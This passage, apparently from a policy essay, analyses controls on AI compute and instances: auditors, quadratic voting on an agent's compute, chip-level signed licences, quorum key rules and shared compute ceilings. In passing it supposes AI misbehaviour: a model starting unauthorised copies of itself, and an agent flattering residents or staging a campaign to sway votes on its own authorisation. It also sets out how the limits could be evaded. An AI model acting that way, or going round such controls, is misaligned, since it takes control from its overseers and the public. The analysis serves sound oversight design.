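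Some of the terms are better than critics suggest. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

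The most important omission for creation authority is that no announced assignment covers how many instances OpenAI runs internally, how much compute they receive or who approved them. Apollo's assignment comes closest. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use, which would presumably include a model starting unauthorised copies of itself, but its assignment would not cover an employee who approved too many copies.

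Time is another constraint. Mother Jones reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Auditors who have to sign daily licences would be under even more time pressure.

Governments have gone further in some respects, but mostly after the event. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with these government AI testing institutes as voluntary. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that its attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". A court can impose consequences that an auditor can't, but usually only after the instances have finished their work.

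A reader can apply the same distinction to Illinois SB 315, or any other law on frontier AI, by checking whether it lets a named person withhold permission before a company uses compute internally. Duties to publish a safety plan, report incidents or admit an auditor would make inspection more reliable, but a company could fulfil all of them and still start as many instances as its hardware allowed.

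Giving every auditor a key could weaken audits. An auditor who has signed a licence has a reason not to find fault with it later, and a company would look harder for a lenient auditor if the auditor could block its work. It might be better for one firm to inspect and a different body to sign, with a rule that the signer can't renew a licence until the inspector has confirmed that the company followed the last one. That would give inspections some force without asking anyone to audit their own decisions. Shared standards for what counts as an inspection would also help. The auditing institute AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

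### Letting affected people vote on compute

Affected citizens are too numerous to hold keys, but they could vote on what the key holders sign. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) work out how such a vote could control the compute of a single AI agent. If the agent helped run a town's electricity grid, for example, residents could spend a special governance currency in each period to authorise or halt it. The currency is separate from compute, and the agent has none of it.

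The support on each side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

where c₁ to cₘ are the contributions of the m people on that side. The formula comes from quadratic funding, a method of paying for public goods that favours projects with many backers.

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each. The square root of 4 is 2, so the five roots add up to 10, and the support is 10², or 100. One objector gives 36, whose square root is 6, so the opposing support is 6², or 36. The objector loses by 100 to 36 despite giving more than the five supporters combined, who gave 20. When everyone on a side gives the same amount, that side's support S is its total contribution multiplied by the number of people, here 20 × 5. When contributions are unequal, the multiplier is smaller, but never less than 1.

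A majority alone doesn't authorise the agent. Three conditions must hold.

- An outside certifier has found that the agent is operating within safe limits.
- The support in favour reaches a participation floor, so that a tiny group can't authorise the agent merely because nobody objected.
- Net support, which is S in favour minus S against, reaches a margin. An agent that is not running has to reach the start margin. One that is already running has to stay at or above the halt margin, which is the same or lower.

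Suppose the floor is 80, the start margin 50 and the halt margin 20. Net support in the example is 64, so the agent starts. If the objector gives 64 in the next period, net support falls to 36. The agent keeps running, although 36 would not have been enough to start it. The gap between the margins prevents the agent from switching on and off whenever a few people change their minds. If instead one of the five supporters drops out, support falls to 64 and net support to 28. The agent then stops because support is below the floor, even though net support is above the halt margin.

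The amount of compute also depends on the vote:

released compute = D × min(safety ceiling, ρ(net support))

D is 1 if the agent is authorised and 0 if it isn't. ρ is a function that rises with net support. If each point of net support releases 10 accelerators, 64 points would release 640. If the certified ceiling is 500, the agent gets 500, and more support can't raise that. At the halt margin the agent would get 200. If it needs 300 to work at all, the town has to raise the halt margin to 30, or a sponsor has to make each point worth more compute.

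The result is a signed compute licence. Chandra and colleagues stress that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. Residents could vote against an agent by a wide margin, and it would still run if the key holders signed. So a vote doesn't remove the need for a quorum of key holders, but it can give them a rule to follow and make it obvious when they break it.

### Reasons to contribute honestly

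Residents lose their contributions if the agent is authorised, and otherwise get them back with a bonus for having contributed early. Chandra and colleagues prove that under these rules a person whom the agent harms never gains by contributing in its favour. The corresponding result for supporters requires that a supporter's contribution and bonus together not exceed what the agent is worth to them. Otherwise a supporter might hope the vote fails in order to collect the bonus.

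They also prove that, in a well-coordinated outcome, the agent runs exactly when everyone's full support would clear the floor and the margin. The proof assumes that people know how much the agent matters to one another and that groups can coordinate. In a real town, residents mostly wouldn't know this and couldn't coordinate. The paper reports no trial with real voters, so nobody knows how many would take part or whether they would understand the square roots.

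The company that runs the agent posts a bond, which goes to objectors whom the agent has demonstrably harmed. In return, the company's liability is capped at the bond as long as it stays within the authorised limits. The cap would attract a company only if it would otherwise face serious liability. Chandra and colleagues accept that a commercial operator has little reason to adopt the scheme as a product feature. They expect a regulator to require it, a cooperative to choose it, or an AI company to use a simpler version as an internal checkpoint.

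The scheme is meant for agents with a definable community, reversible effects and results that somebody can verify, such as those used in grid management or shared scientific computing. It excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, where the safety ceiling has to apply instead of a vote. Somebody also has to judge whether the agent did harm, because chips can't make that judgment.

These exclusions cover much of what makes creation authority dangerous. It isn't obvious who should vote on a few thousand research agents that improve their own successors, since almost anyone could be affected, and the agents' mistakes may not be reversible. For such agents, the certifier who sets the ceiling has more power than all the voters. Choosing that certifier raises the same questions about knowledge, motives and removal as choosing a key holder.

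### One person posing as nine

The formula rewards breadth, so it also rewards pretending to be many people. If the objector in the example registers nine identities and gives 4 through each, the opposing support becomes

(9 × √4)² = 18² = 324

instead of 36. The objector has spent nothing extra, and the five supporters now lose by 324 to 100. An honest objector would have to contribute 324, nine times as much, to have the same effect.

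Fewer identities would have been enough. Two identities giving 18 each produce 72 in opposition, which reduces net support to 28, below the start margin of 50. Three giving 12 each produce 108, more than the supporters' 100. Splitting a contribution equally among m identities multiplies its effect by m. A company that wanted its own agent authorised could use the same method to increase support.

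Chandra and colleagues assume that something outside their mechanism guarantees every voter is a distinct human. They also rely on others to deal with collusion, which is a large assumption because checking identities doesn't prevent it. The objector could give 4 to each of nine friends and ask them to object. All nine would be real people, and the total would still be 324.

An ordinary vote has the same weakness, since nine false identities can outvote five honest voters. Weighting votes only by money avoids this, because 36 split among nine identities still totals 36, but then the richest voter usually wins. A rule that gives weight to the number of people needs a reliable way to identify them, and AI may make that harder if it can pass identity checks cheaply.

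The agent can also influence the real voters. It could behave especially well just before each vote, flatter the residents it deals with, or run a campaign that looks like a local movement. Persuading one more person to give 4 would raise support from 100 to 144. Persuading all five existing supporters to give 5 instead of 4 would raise it only to 125, even though it would bring in more currency. Under this formula, the agent therefore gains the most support by recruiting new people with mild opinions, who are probably the easiest to persuade.

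Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. They suggest basing liability on verified outcomes instead of public opinion, separating the agent's operators from those who govern it, and treating a halt as a pause for review. These measures would make manipulation less rewarding but wouldn't prevent it. Banning the agent from communicating with voters about the vote would also be sensible, but an agent that provides a public service will still make an impression on the public.

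### Several agents under one ceiling

Chandra and colleagues' model covers one agent, and they leave a ceiling shared by several agents to future work. Sharing a ceiling would require some awkward choices. Suppose a town has 800 accelerators and three agents, for electricity, traffic and waste collection, with net support of 64, 36 and 20 points. At 10 accelerators per point, they would receive 640, 360 and 200, a total of 1,200, which is 400 more than the town has.

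The town could scale everything down by a third, giving electricity about 427, traffic 240 and waste collection 133. But if the waste agent needs at least 150 to run, the town should divide its 133 between the other two. The town could instead serve the most popular agent first. Electricity would take 640 and leave 160. If the traffic agent needs at least 200, it couldn't run, but the waste agent could, despite having the least support. Neither rule is obviously right, so the voters would need to choose one before they knew which agent it favoured.

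The town would also have to decide whether residents get a separate stock of currency for each agent. If they do, a company could relabel its electricity agent as two agents and collect 64 points for each, doubling its claim on the accelerators. With a single stock for all agents, each supporter would give 2 points to each half and the objector would give 18 points against each. Each half would then have net support of 50 − 18 = 32, for a total of 64, the same as the undivided agent. A single stock seems safer, although it forces residents who care about several agents to divide their influence among them.

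Each agent's safety certificate might no longer be enough either. An agent that sets electricity prices and another that schedules car charging could each be safe alone but cause a blackout together. Ten agents have 45 pairs to check, plus any larger groups. And if an authorised agent can create others, residents who vote on that agent alone could end up with 121, so the vote has to cover the agent and all its descendants, and every child's compute has to come out of its parent's allocation.

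### When creating an instance creates a vote

So far the voters have all been human, but AI systems could also be given votes. A company might let its agents vote on how to divide compute, because they know which projects are stuck. A society might decide that some AI systems have interests that deserve political weight. In both cases, whoever can create instances can add votes by creating more of them.

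Suppose each instance has one vote, and two departments have 5,000 accelerators each and run 20 instances on each accelerator, so that each department has 100,000 votes. If one of them halves the compute per instance, it has 200,000 votes, two-thirds of the total, without any more accelerators. If the company then redivides its accelerators in proportion to the votes after each vote, that department gets two-thirds of them after the first vote, and casts 80% of the votes in the second and 97% in the fifth.

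The extra votes would add very little judgement, because instances of the same model tend to make the same errors. For the same reason, three instances of one model should never count as three signatures in a quorum.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the political version of this problem. Digital minds here are machine minds that might have conscious experiences, desires, and the capacity to reason and make decisions. They could multiply into an enormous majority within a fraction of a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over property rights and welfare payments.

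They ask what people would do if humans could copy themselves. Such a society would probably change its constitution so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They argue that if this change would be fair to those humans, a similar one may be fair to digital minds. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is blunter, though it describes all its propositions as tentative. It says that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

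One modification would have the creator share their vote with the copies. If a person made nine copies, all ten individuals would have a tenth of a vote each, so copying would gain no extra voting power. Somebody would need to keep a register of who copied whom. The rule also gets less fair over time, because copies that have led separate lives for years may disagree about everything and still have only a tenth of a vote each. It is also unclear how the rule would apply when the creator is a company, which has no vote to share.

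Sharing currency among copies would not work under the formula in *Resourced Authority* if each copy counted as a separate person. An objector with 36 units who split them equally among nine copies would increase their total from 36 points to 324. To prevent this, the formula would have to add up the contributions of all related copies before taking the square root.

Another modification is to give each model one vote, however many instances it has. This would stop someone from gaining votes by starting more instances. But making a slightly altered version of a model can cost little, so a creator could produce 1,000 versions with the same opinions. The rule would have to define how different two models must be to get separate votes, and people would then have an incentive to build models that differ just enough.

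Society could regulate creation instead. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits issued by quota, and bonds that cover the needs of the new minds. A bond protects the minds from neglect but protects elections poorly. At $1,000 a copy, 100,000 votes would require a bond of $100 million, which a large company could easily post and might eventually get back. Permits limit the number of votes directly, but whoever issues them can decide which side of an election grows, so issuing them would require a quorum whose members don't all belong to one side.

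Some people would ignore the permits. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully. This would remove much of the reason for making them, if officials could identify the illegal copies. It would also penalise minds for something their creator did, which is hard to justify if they have the same moral status as everyone else.

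The simplest remedy is to give AI instances no vote, as *Resourced Authority* does. This seems right at present for decisions about compute. A company can still ask its agents which projects are stuck and treat the answers as advice. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether current or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree, so there is some chance that the rule wrongs these systems. But votes would be an odd way to protect an instance that might exist for ten minutes and whose weights somebody else chose. Limits on how people may treat AI systems could protect them better, without letting the holders of creation authority create enough instances to win a vote.

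## Enforcing signed limits in AI chips

A signed licence is effective only if the hardware will not run without one. If scheduling software checks the licence, the owner of the machines can replace that software. A check built into the chip is much harder to evade and can enforce the limit even in a data centre that outsiders never enter.

### One licence, from signature to stop

Suppose a 3-of-5 quorum wants to license an accelerator to do 100 hours of full-speed work within a week. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes circuits that could enforce most of this limit. With a clock added, the licence would work as follows.

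1. The accelerator starts with an allowance of zero, so it can't do any work. It generates a random one-time number, and the operator sends this to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that number. The operator can't use the licence again or transfer it to another chip, because the numbers won't match.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds 100 hours to its allowance. It holds no secret key, so an attacker who opens it finds nothing that would help to forge a licence.
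4. The chip reduces the allowance as it works. Petrie's circuits count operations, but hours at full speed are easier to follow.
5. With perhaps ten hours left, the operator saves the work and requests another licence. If it arrives in time, the work continues without a break.
6. Otherwise the chip stops. At full speed it exhausts the allowance after 100 hours. At half speed it uses only 84 hours in the week, and the licence expires with 16 hours unspent.

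Without the clock, an operator could leave the chip idle and save the allowance for later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out this risk and suggests requiring usage reports if a chip has only a counter.

A complete stop may be unnecessarily drastic. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that stopping a chip also disrupts harmless work on the same system, and proposes limits that can vary continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme called offline licensing, which it attributes to the research organisation RAND. Under this scheme, a chip without a current licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Even then, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators could do the work of 100 at full performance, enough for 2,000 instances at the earlier rate of 20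 per accelerator.

Chandra and colleagues' voting scheme adds a maximum, fixed in the hardware, that no licence can exceed. If the signers typed 12,000 units instead of 1,200, the chip would still release no more than that maximum.

### Why renewal becomes the moment of control

None of these checks needs a network connection. The key, the counter and the clock are inside the chip, and a licence can arrive by any route, including on a hand-carried storage device.

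*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a chip's licence is the only reliable way to switch it off remotely. A remote stop command would be much less reliable, because the owner controls every cable into the machine and could block the command. Cutting the connection would not keep a licensed chip running, because its allowance would keep falling and no new licence could reach it.

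The disadvantage is delay. If licences last three months and the issuer discovers a problem the day after a renewal, the instances could run for almost three more months. For a problem that emerges at a random time, the average wait is about 45 days with three-month licences and 12 hours with daily ones. In *flexHEG*, a talk on such chips, Davidad suggests updating their rules about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. That would mean 144 updates a day, far too many for people to review individually, so they would have to approve policies and let software apply them.

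Davidad also wants the chips to work behind a data diode, a link that physically carries data in but not out, so that a dangerous AI system could not send anything to the outside world. This conflicts with the first step above, in which a random number leaves the building. Petrie's alternative combines an identifier with a counter that goes up with each licence, so the issuer could presumably work out the next number without hearing from the chip. Each licence would use up one bit of permanent memory, or about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences.

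### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A counter can enforce only a simple limit. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which could enforce many kinds of rule and accept new ones later. Each accelerator, or small group of them, would share a sealed enclosure with a separate chip called a guarantee processor. This chip would inspect the data and instructions going in and out and could block them.

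The guarantee processor could require a licence for large training runs, or let a model run only with its safeguards on. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can read them. This would be especially useful against unauthorised replication, because someone who copied the weights to machines without approved chips couldn't start any instances from them.

Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the path that data takes to the accelerator, perhaps in the network card that connects each machine to the rest of the data centre. The processor would then read the traffic itself instead of relying on the accelerator's records. It could check a calculation by repeating a random sample of the work. They suggest making the processor about as fast as one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell chip, a recent Nvidia accelerator.

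The enclosure protects both chips from anyone who opens the machine to alter them. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has broken in. That may deter an owner who fears being caught, but not one willing to break the rules openly. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the break-in and destroys the chip's secret keys or the chip itself, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

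Cooling makes such an enclosure difficult to build. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's probe.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

Enforcing a ceiling on total compute doesn't require the accelerators to communicate. If the issuer gives each of 500 accelerators a 100-hour licence, together they can use at most 50,000 accelerator-hours. The issuer only has to keep the total of the licences within the ceiling, as a parent agent must with its children's allocations.

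Working out how much compute went into a particular result, such as a trained model, is harder because accelerators pass work back and forth. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and sends the result back, labelled 3,000. If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although only 3,000 took place.

Petrie and Aarne propose sending a list with the data instead of a single total. The list has one entry per accelerator, here 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A guarantee processor that receives a list keeps the higher figure for each accelerator, and the entries are added together only at the end. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data large clusters normally exchange.

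A developer could still hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new training data. The guarantee processor could therefore require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or delay its use. If each run may use 10²⁶ operations and saved results are held for three months, a developer who wanted to use 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs and more than two years.

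### How a quorum changes the quorum

Each guarantee processor stores a list of public keys and the number of signatures an update needs. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can replace both. For example, if five organisations control the rules and any three can approve an update, three of them could sign one that admits two more members and requires five signatures out of seven.

Three of the original five organisations sign an update containing seven keys and a new threshold of five signatures. The chip checks the update under the old rule, finds three valid signatures from different members and installs it, so nobody has to replace any hardware. The three organisations that approved the change can then no longer approve anything by themselves.

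Three members could also use this procedure to expel the other two, or to give one organisation sole control. Changes to the membership should therefore need more signatures than routine updates. Petrie and Aarne allow for this, with a supermajority for major changes and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Requiring all five signatures would be risky, because losing a single key would prevent any further change to the membership. Requiring four looks better, since the group could still replace one lost key, but three members couldn't take over.

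Owners might not install an update that restricts them, so each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. An owner who ignores the update can continue under the current licence, but the next licence won't work until the chip has the new rules.

### Ruling out future rules

The members may also want to promise never to add certain rules, such as one making chips report their location. A promise in the ordinary rules would be weak because the next update could delete it. Davidad wants some updates to irreversibly restrict all later ones.

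To block certain rules permanently, the chip would need a bottom layer of software that no update could change. That layer would keep a list of forbidden rules, allow additions to the list but never deletions, and check each new update against it. The chip would reject any update that contained a forbidden rule, even if every member had signed it.

Petrie and colleagues, including David Dalrymple (Davidad), think this is most likely not feasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define "reporting a location" precisely enough for software to recognise every rule that amounts to it. The bottom layer would also have to be correct from the start, because nobody could repair it later. Even with a perfect version, the issuer could email the owner to ask for the location and refuse to renew the licence until the owner answered.

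A more modest promise would be a baseline ruleset, a set of uses that the chip always allows, even without a licence. It might cover clusters too small to be very dangerous, or models that the authorities have approved. The baseline would protect owners from an issuer who refused licences unfairly. But if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, anyone with suitable chips could keep starting instances of it, and the quorum could not use the chips to stop them.

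### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's September 2025 proposal divides enforcement among thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block checks its own licence, keeps its own allowance and controls some essential part of the accelerator, such as a switch that routes data. If enough blocks stop, the chip can't calculate correctly.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. If the chip relied on a single guarantee processor instead, one serious flaw could be enough to let an attacker bypass the limit.

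The blocks are harder to defeat partly because they can only count operations and stop. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work. The public keys are fixed in the circuits, so a quorum that expected to change its members would have to use a threshold signature.

Each block also generates its own one-time number and needs its own licence. If 500 accelerators contained 1,000 blocks each, a single renewal would require 500,000 signatures. People could approve the renewal as a whole, but software would have to produce the signatures. An attacker who controlled that software could sign extra licences, so the software would need as much protection as the key holders' machines.

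Ansari notes that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, while a single guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. Adapting the performance counters already in the H100 would be cheaper, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined attacker, because the counters were meant for debugging and the chip's low-level software, or firmware, can access them. He suggests using the counters where operators cooperate and keeping enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

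### Limiting compute is easier than limiting instances

A chip with a protected counter and clock can count the operations it performs and measure how long it runs. A guarantee processor might also identify the model by comparing a fingerprint of the loaded weights with the one on the licence.

Neither can establish what the work is for or whether it later did harm. Petrie and colleagues note that a search for vulnerabilities in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

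Agents are also hard to count. An accelerator processes many contexts together, and a guarantee processor could perhaps count them. But the software that turns a model's output into an agent's actions can run on ordinary processors elsewhere. It could let ten agents take turns using one context, or give one agent ten contexts, and the accelerator would perform much the same calculations.

Davidad nevertheless suggests a global limit of 50,000 permits, tradable like taxi medallions, for running advanced agents trained with reinforcement learning. A chip could easily check that an operator had a permit, but not that only one agent was using the permit. An operator could give one agent 100 accelerators and have it switch rapidly between the tasks of 100 slower agents. To prevent this, each permit would need a compute limit. If that limit were one accelerator, the scheme would amount to a ceiling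 of 50,000 accelerators, divided equally among the permits.

A compute limit for a named model restricts the combined output of all its instances. Suppose a model performs about 200 billion operations for each token. A licence for 10¹⁸ operations then covers about five million tokens, whether one instance writes them all or 1,000 instances write 5,000 each. The licence would cover many more tokens only if the same model could run with far fewer operations per token.

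Limiting the number of instances as well would require trusted software. Petrie and Aarne describe systems in which developers can reach the hardware only through an approved programming framework. Such a framework could register every instance and refuse to start any beyond the limit. The guarantee processor would ensure that the operator used the framework, but auditors would still have to check that each registered instance was really one agent.

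### Weaknesses and the designers' replies

Adding these mechanisms to new chips would not affect accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful in frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Controlling instances would probably take longer, because a chip too slow to train a leading model may still be able to run one.

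In reply, the designers propose fitting guarantee processors to existing machines or changing their firmware, which could take two to four years if integration went smoothly. However, an attacker could detach an added component more easily than one built into the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that the transition will be long and predicts that the share of ungoverned compute will fall as new hardware spreads.

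Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that states, the most capable attackers, can probably break into the best current enclosures, though the cost per chip is uncertain. That cost matters because opening ten chips in a laboratory releases very little compute, while opening 10,000 would be expensive and hard to hide from inspectors. Ansari therefore argues that tampering must be detectable, as in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible. This is reasonable for a state that wants to avoid discovery, but the self-destruct mechanism would have to stop a state willing to break an agreement openly. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats resistance to states as a more ambitious goal.

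A state could also tamper with the design at the factory. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design.

A faulty update could stop every accelerator that installed it, or remove their limits. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. That would help if one processor malfunctioned, but not if the rule itself was wrong, because all three would apply it. Davidad puts more weight on formal verification, which mathematically proves that software meets its specification, but the specification could still be wrong. Trying each update on a few accelerators first would be sensible, though in an emergency there might be no time for it.

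A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends a quorum, backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. Backups make loss less likely but give a thief more places to try. Separate keys limit the damage. If 100,000 chips were divided into ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them.

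Abuse by the key's rightful holders is harder to prevent. An issuer could let a critic's licence lapse, or demand an unrelated favour before renewing it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company compared them to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, because customers may avoid chips that somebody else can turn off. But its objection is good if a single government or company holds the key.

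Requiring a quorum of governments to sign the limits only partly protects chip owners. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. If one signature is enough, the most permissive government sets the limit. A 3-of-5 rule avoids both extremes. A baseline ruleset would protect owners further, but would leave some compute outside the quorum's control.

### What exists in late 2026

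| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Counters for operations, memory access and power | In products, but not secure enough for enforcement |
| Attestation of accelerators | In products |
| Software that reports which chips a data centre has and where they are | In products |
| Licences that unlock features of a processor | In products, such as Intel On Demand |
| Flexible guarantees based on measuring power | Prototype |
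| Compute allowances enforced by signed licences on AI accelerators | On paper |
| Secure counting across many accelerators | On paper |
| Thousands of security blocks in each chip | On paper |
| Approval of training runs by several parties, enforced in hardware | On paper |
| Permanent limits on future rules | On paper |

The list of unbuilt parts relies mainly on the designers' own descriptions and on Ansari's April 2026 review. Ansari judged that on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still needed research, and called multiparty control speculative because no prototype existed. Companies or governments may have unpublished work on these parts.

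Attestation has advanced the most. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's secure computing features did not yet support work spread over several accelerators. Intel's documentation now lists attestation for multiple H100 or B200 chips, though this is still far from metering a whole data centre. An open-source foundation for the guarantee processor is also in development. OpenTitan is one of the security chip designs that Petrie and Aarne recommend, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* describes a new version with cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

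Nvidia sells a service that monitors AI chips, but none that enforces limits on them. The service, Fleet Intelligence, tracks the condition of data-centre chips and, according to Nvidia, uses cryptography to verify their integrity. In December 2025 Nvidia described the service as optional and said that its accelerators had no tracking hardware or kill switches. A year later the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips. The service already covered more than 100,000 accelerators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

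American lawmakers have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location of advanced chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Even a perfect location check would not limit how many instances a chip's owner could run on it.

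A company that wanted signed limits on its instances today would have to enforce them in its scheduling software. Attestation could give an outsider good evidence that the approved software had run on particular machines, but Petrie and Aarne note that it would not prevent the company from running different software there later.

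## Sharing one ceiling among companies and states

Several companies or states could limit one another by agreeing to share a single compute ceiling. They would have to settle how much compute each gets, who can change the figures and how the others would know if somebody cheated.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, three companies or states in such an agreement, own 80,000, 70,000 and 50,000 accelerators. They agree to run no more than 120,000 in total, so 80,000 must stand idle, and they have to decide whose.

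### Four ways to divide the ceiling

The members could fix equal shares of 40,000 accelerators each. Cedar would do best, because it would idle only 10,000 accelerators while Alder would idle 40,000. As long as the agreement forbids selling shares, no member can accumulate a larger one, but each member keeps its own efficiency gains. At the earlier rate of 20 instances per accelerator, each member can run 800,000 instances. If Cedar's engineers halve the compute per instance, Cedar can run 1.6 million, which is half of all the instances on a third of the compute. The members could restore the old total by cutting the ceiling by a quarter, but Alder and Birch would then fall to 600,000 instances each because of an improvement Cedar made.

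Shares could instead follow existing capacity, which gives Alder 48,000, Birch 42,000 and Cedar 30,000. This is probably the easiest rule to agree on, since every member idles 40% of its hardware, but it favours whoever built the most before the talks. It also rewards members for buying hardware before the count. If Cedar heard about the rule in advance and bought another 50,000 accelerators, its share would rise from 25% to 40%. The members should therefore count capacity on a date that has already passed. They should also count computing power instead of chips, or a member could gain compute by replacing old chips with faster ones. Efficiency gains in software again stay with whoever makes them. If the members recount every year, the richest member can increase its share by buying hardware it isn't yet allowed to run.

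An auction of 120,000 one-year permits, which buyers could resell, would favour members with money and whoever receives the proceeds. It would also shift compute toward members that use it more efficiently. If Cedar halves the compute each instance needs, a permit may be worth about twice as much to Cedar as to the others. If each member starts with 40,000 permits, and Cedar buys 20,000 from each of its rivals and rents their idle accelerators, Cedar then runs 3.2 million of the 4 million instances. This outcome serves the aim of getting the most work out of the compute, but not the aim of stopping any member from pulling far ahead.

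Unused permits can accumulate even without an efficiency gain, because a rich member could buy them to hold back its rivals. The agreement could cap each member's holdings, count subsidiaries and close partners as one holder, and cancel unused permits. Davidad's tradable permits for advanced agents would need similar limits.

With a common pool, a committee awards compute project by project. This favors members with persuasive applications and gives the committee something close to creation authority. When an applicant becomes more efficient, the committee can award it less next time and return the saved compute to the pool, which would give applicants a reason to hide their improvements. Nobody can hoard awards that expire, but a member with good results from its last award may keep winning, as a well-funded team can inside a company.

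A mixture of these rules looks better than any one of them. Fixed shares could cover most of the ceiling, with a small pool set aside for safety and defensive work, and members could trade only through short leases.

If the members are states, each must divide its share among its own companies without exceeding that share. The states also need a rule for which state's share covers an accelerator that a company from Alder owns in Birch and rents to a customer in Cedar. Counting by territory is probably simplest, because the state where the hardware is located can send inspectors.

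### When a quarter of the votes is worth nothing

The members also have to vote on changes, such as a higher ceiling. Suppose votes are allotted in proportion to existing capacity, so that Alder has 40%, Birch 35% and Cedar 25%, and a change needs at least two thirds of the votes.

| In favour | Votes | Needs two thirds | Needs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | 75% | Passes | Passes |
| Alder and Cedar | 65% | Fails | Passes |
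| Birch and Cedar | 60% | Fails | Passes |
| All three | 100% | Passes | Passes |

Under the two-thirds rule, a change passes if Alder and Birch both approve it and fails otherwise, so Cedar's vote never affects the outcome.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without that member. Alder and Birch are each decisive in two combinations and Cedar in none, so Alder and Birch each have half the power and Cedar has none. With a 60% threshold, any two members could approve a change, and Cedar, with a quarter of the votes, would have as much power as Alder, with 40%.

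A small trade can have the same effect as a new threshold. If Birch sells 2,000 of its 42,000 permits to Alder and the votes go with them, Alder and Cedar together hold exactly two thirds of the votes. Birch has then lost its veto by selling less than 5% of its permits, and may not realise this until it is outvoted. Leases of compute should therefore not transfer votes.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a similar problem among states in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the report on flexHEGs (the sealed accelerators with guarantee processors). They warn that if a major state lacks the votes to block a change, other states could collude against it, for instance by slowing down the type of chip it mostly uses. They expect major states to insist that every change carry their signature, which would effectively let the most risk-tolerant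 of them set the rules. A bloc of smaller states could hold one such signature jointly.

### Checking what chips did or controlling what they can do

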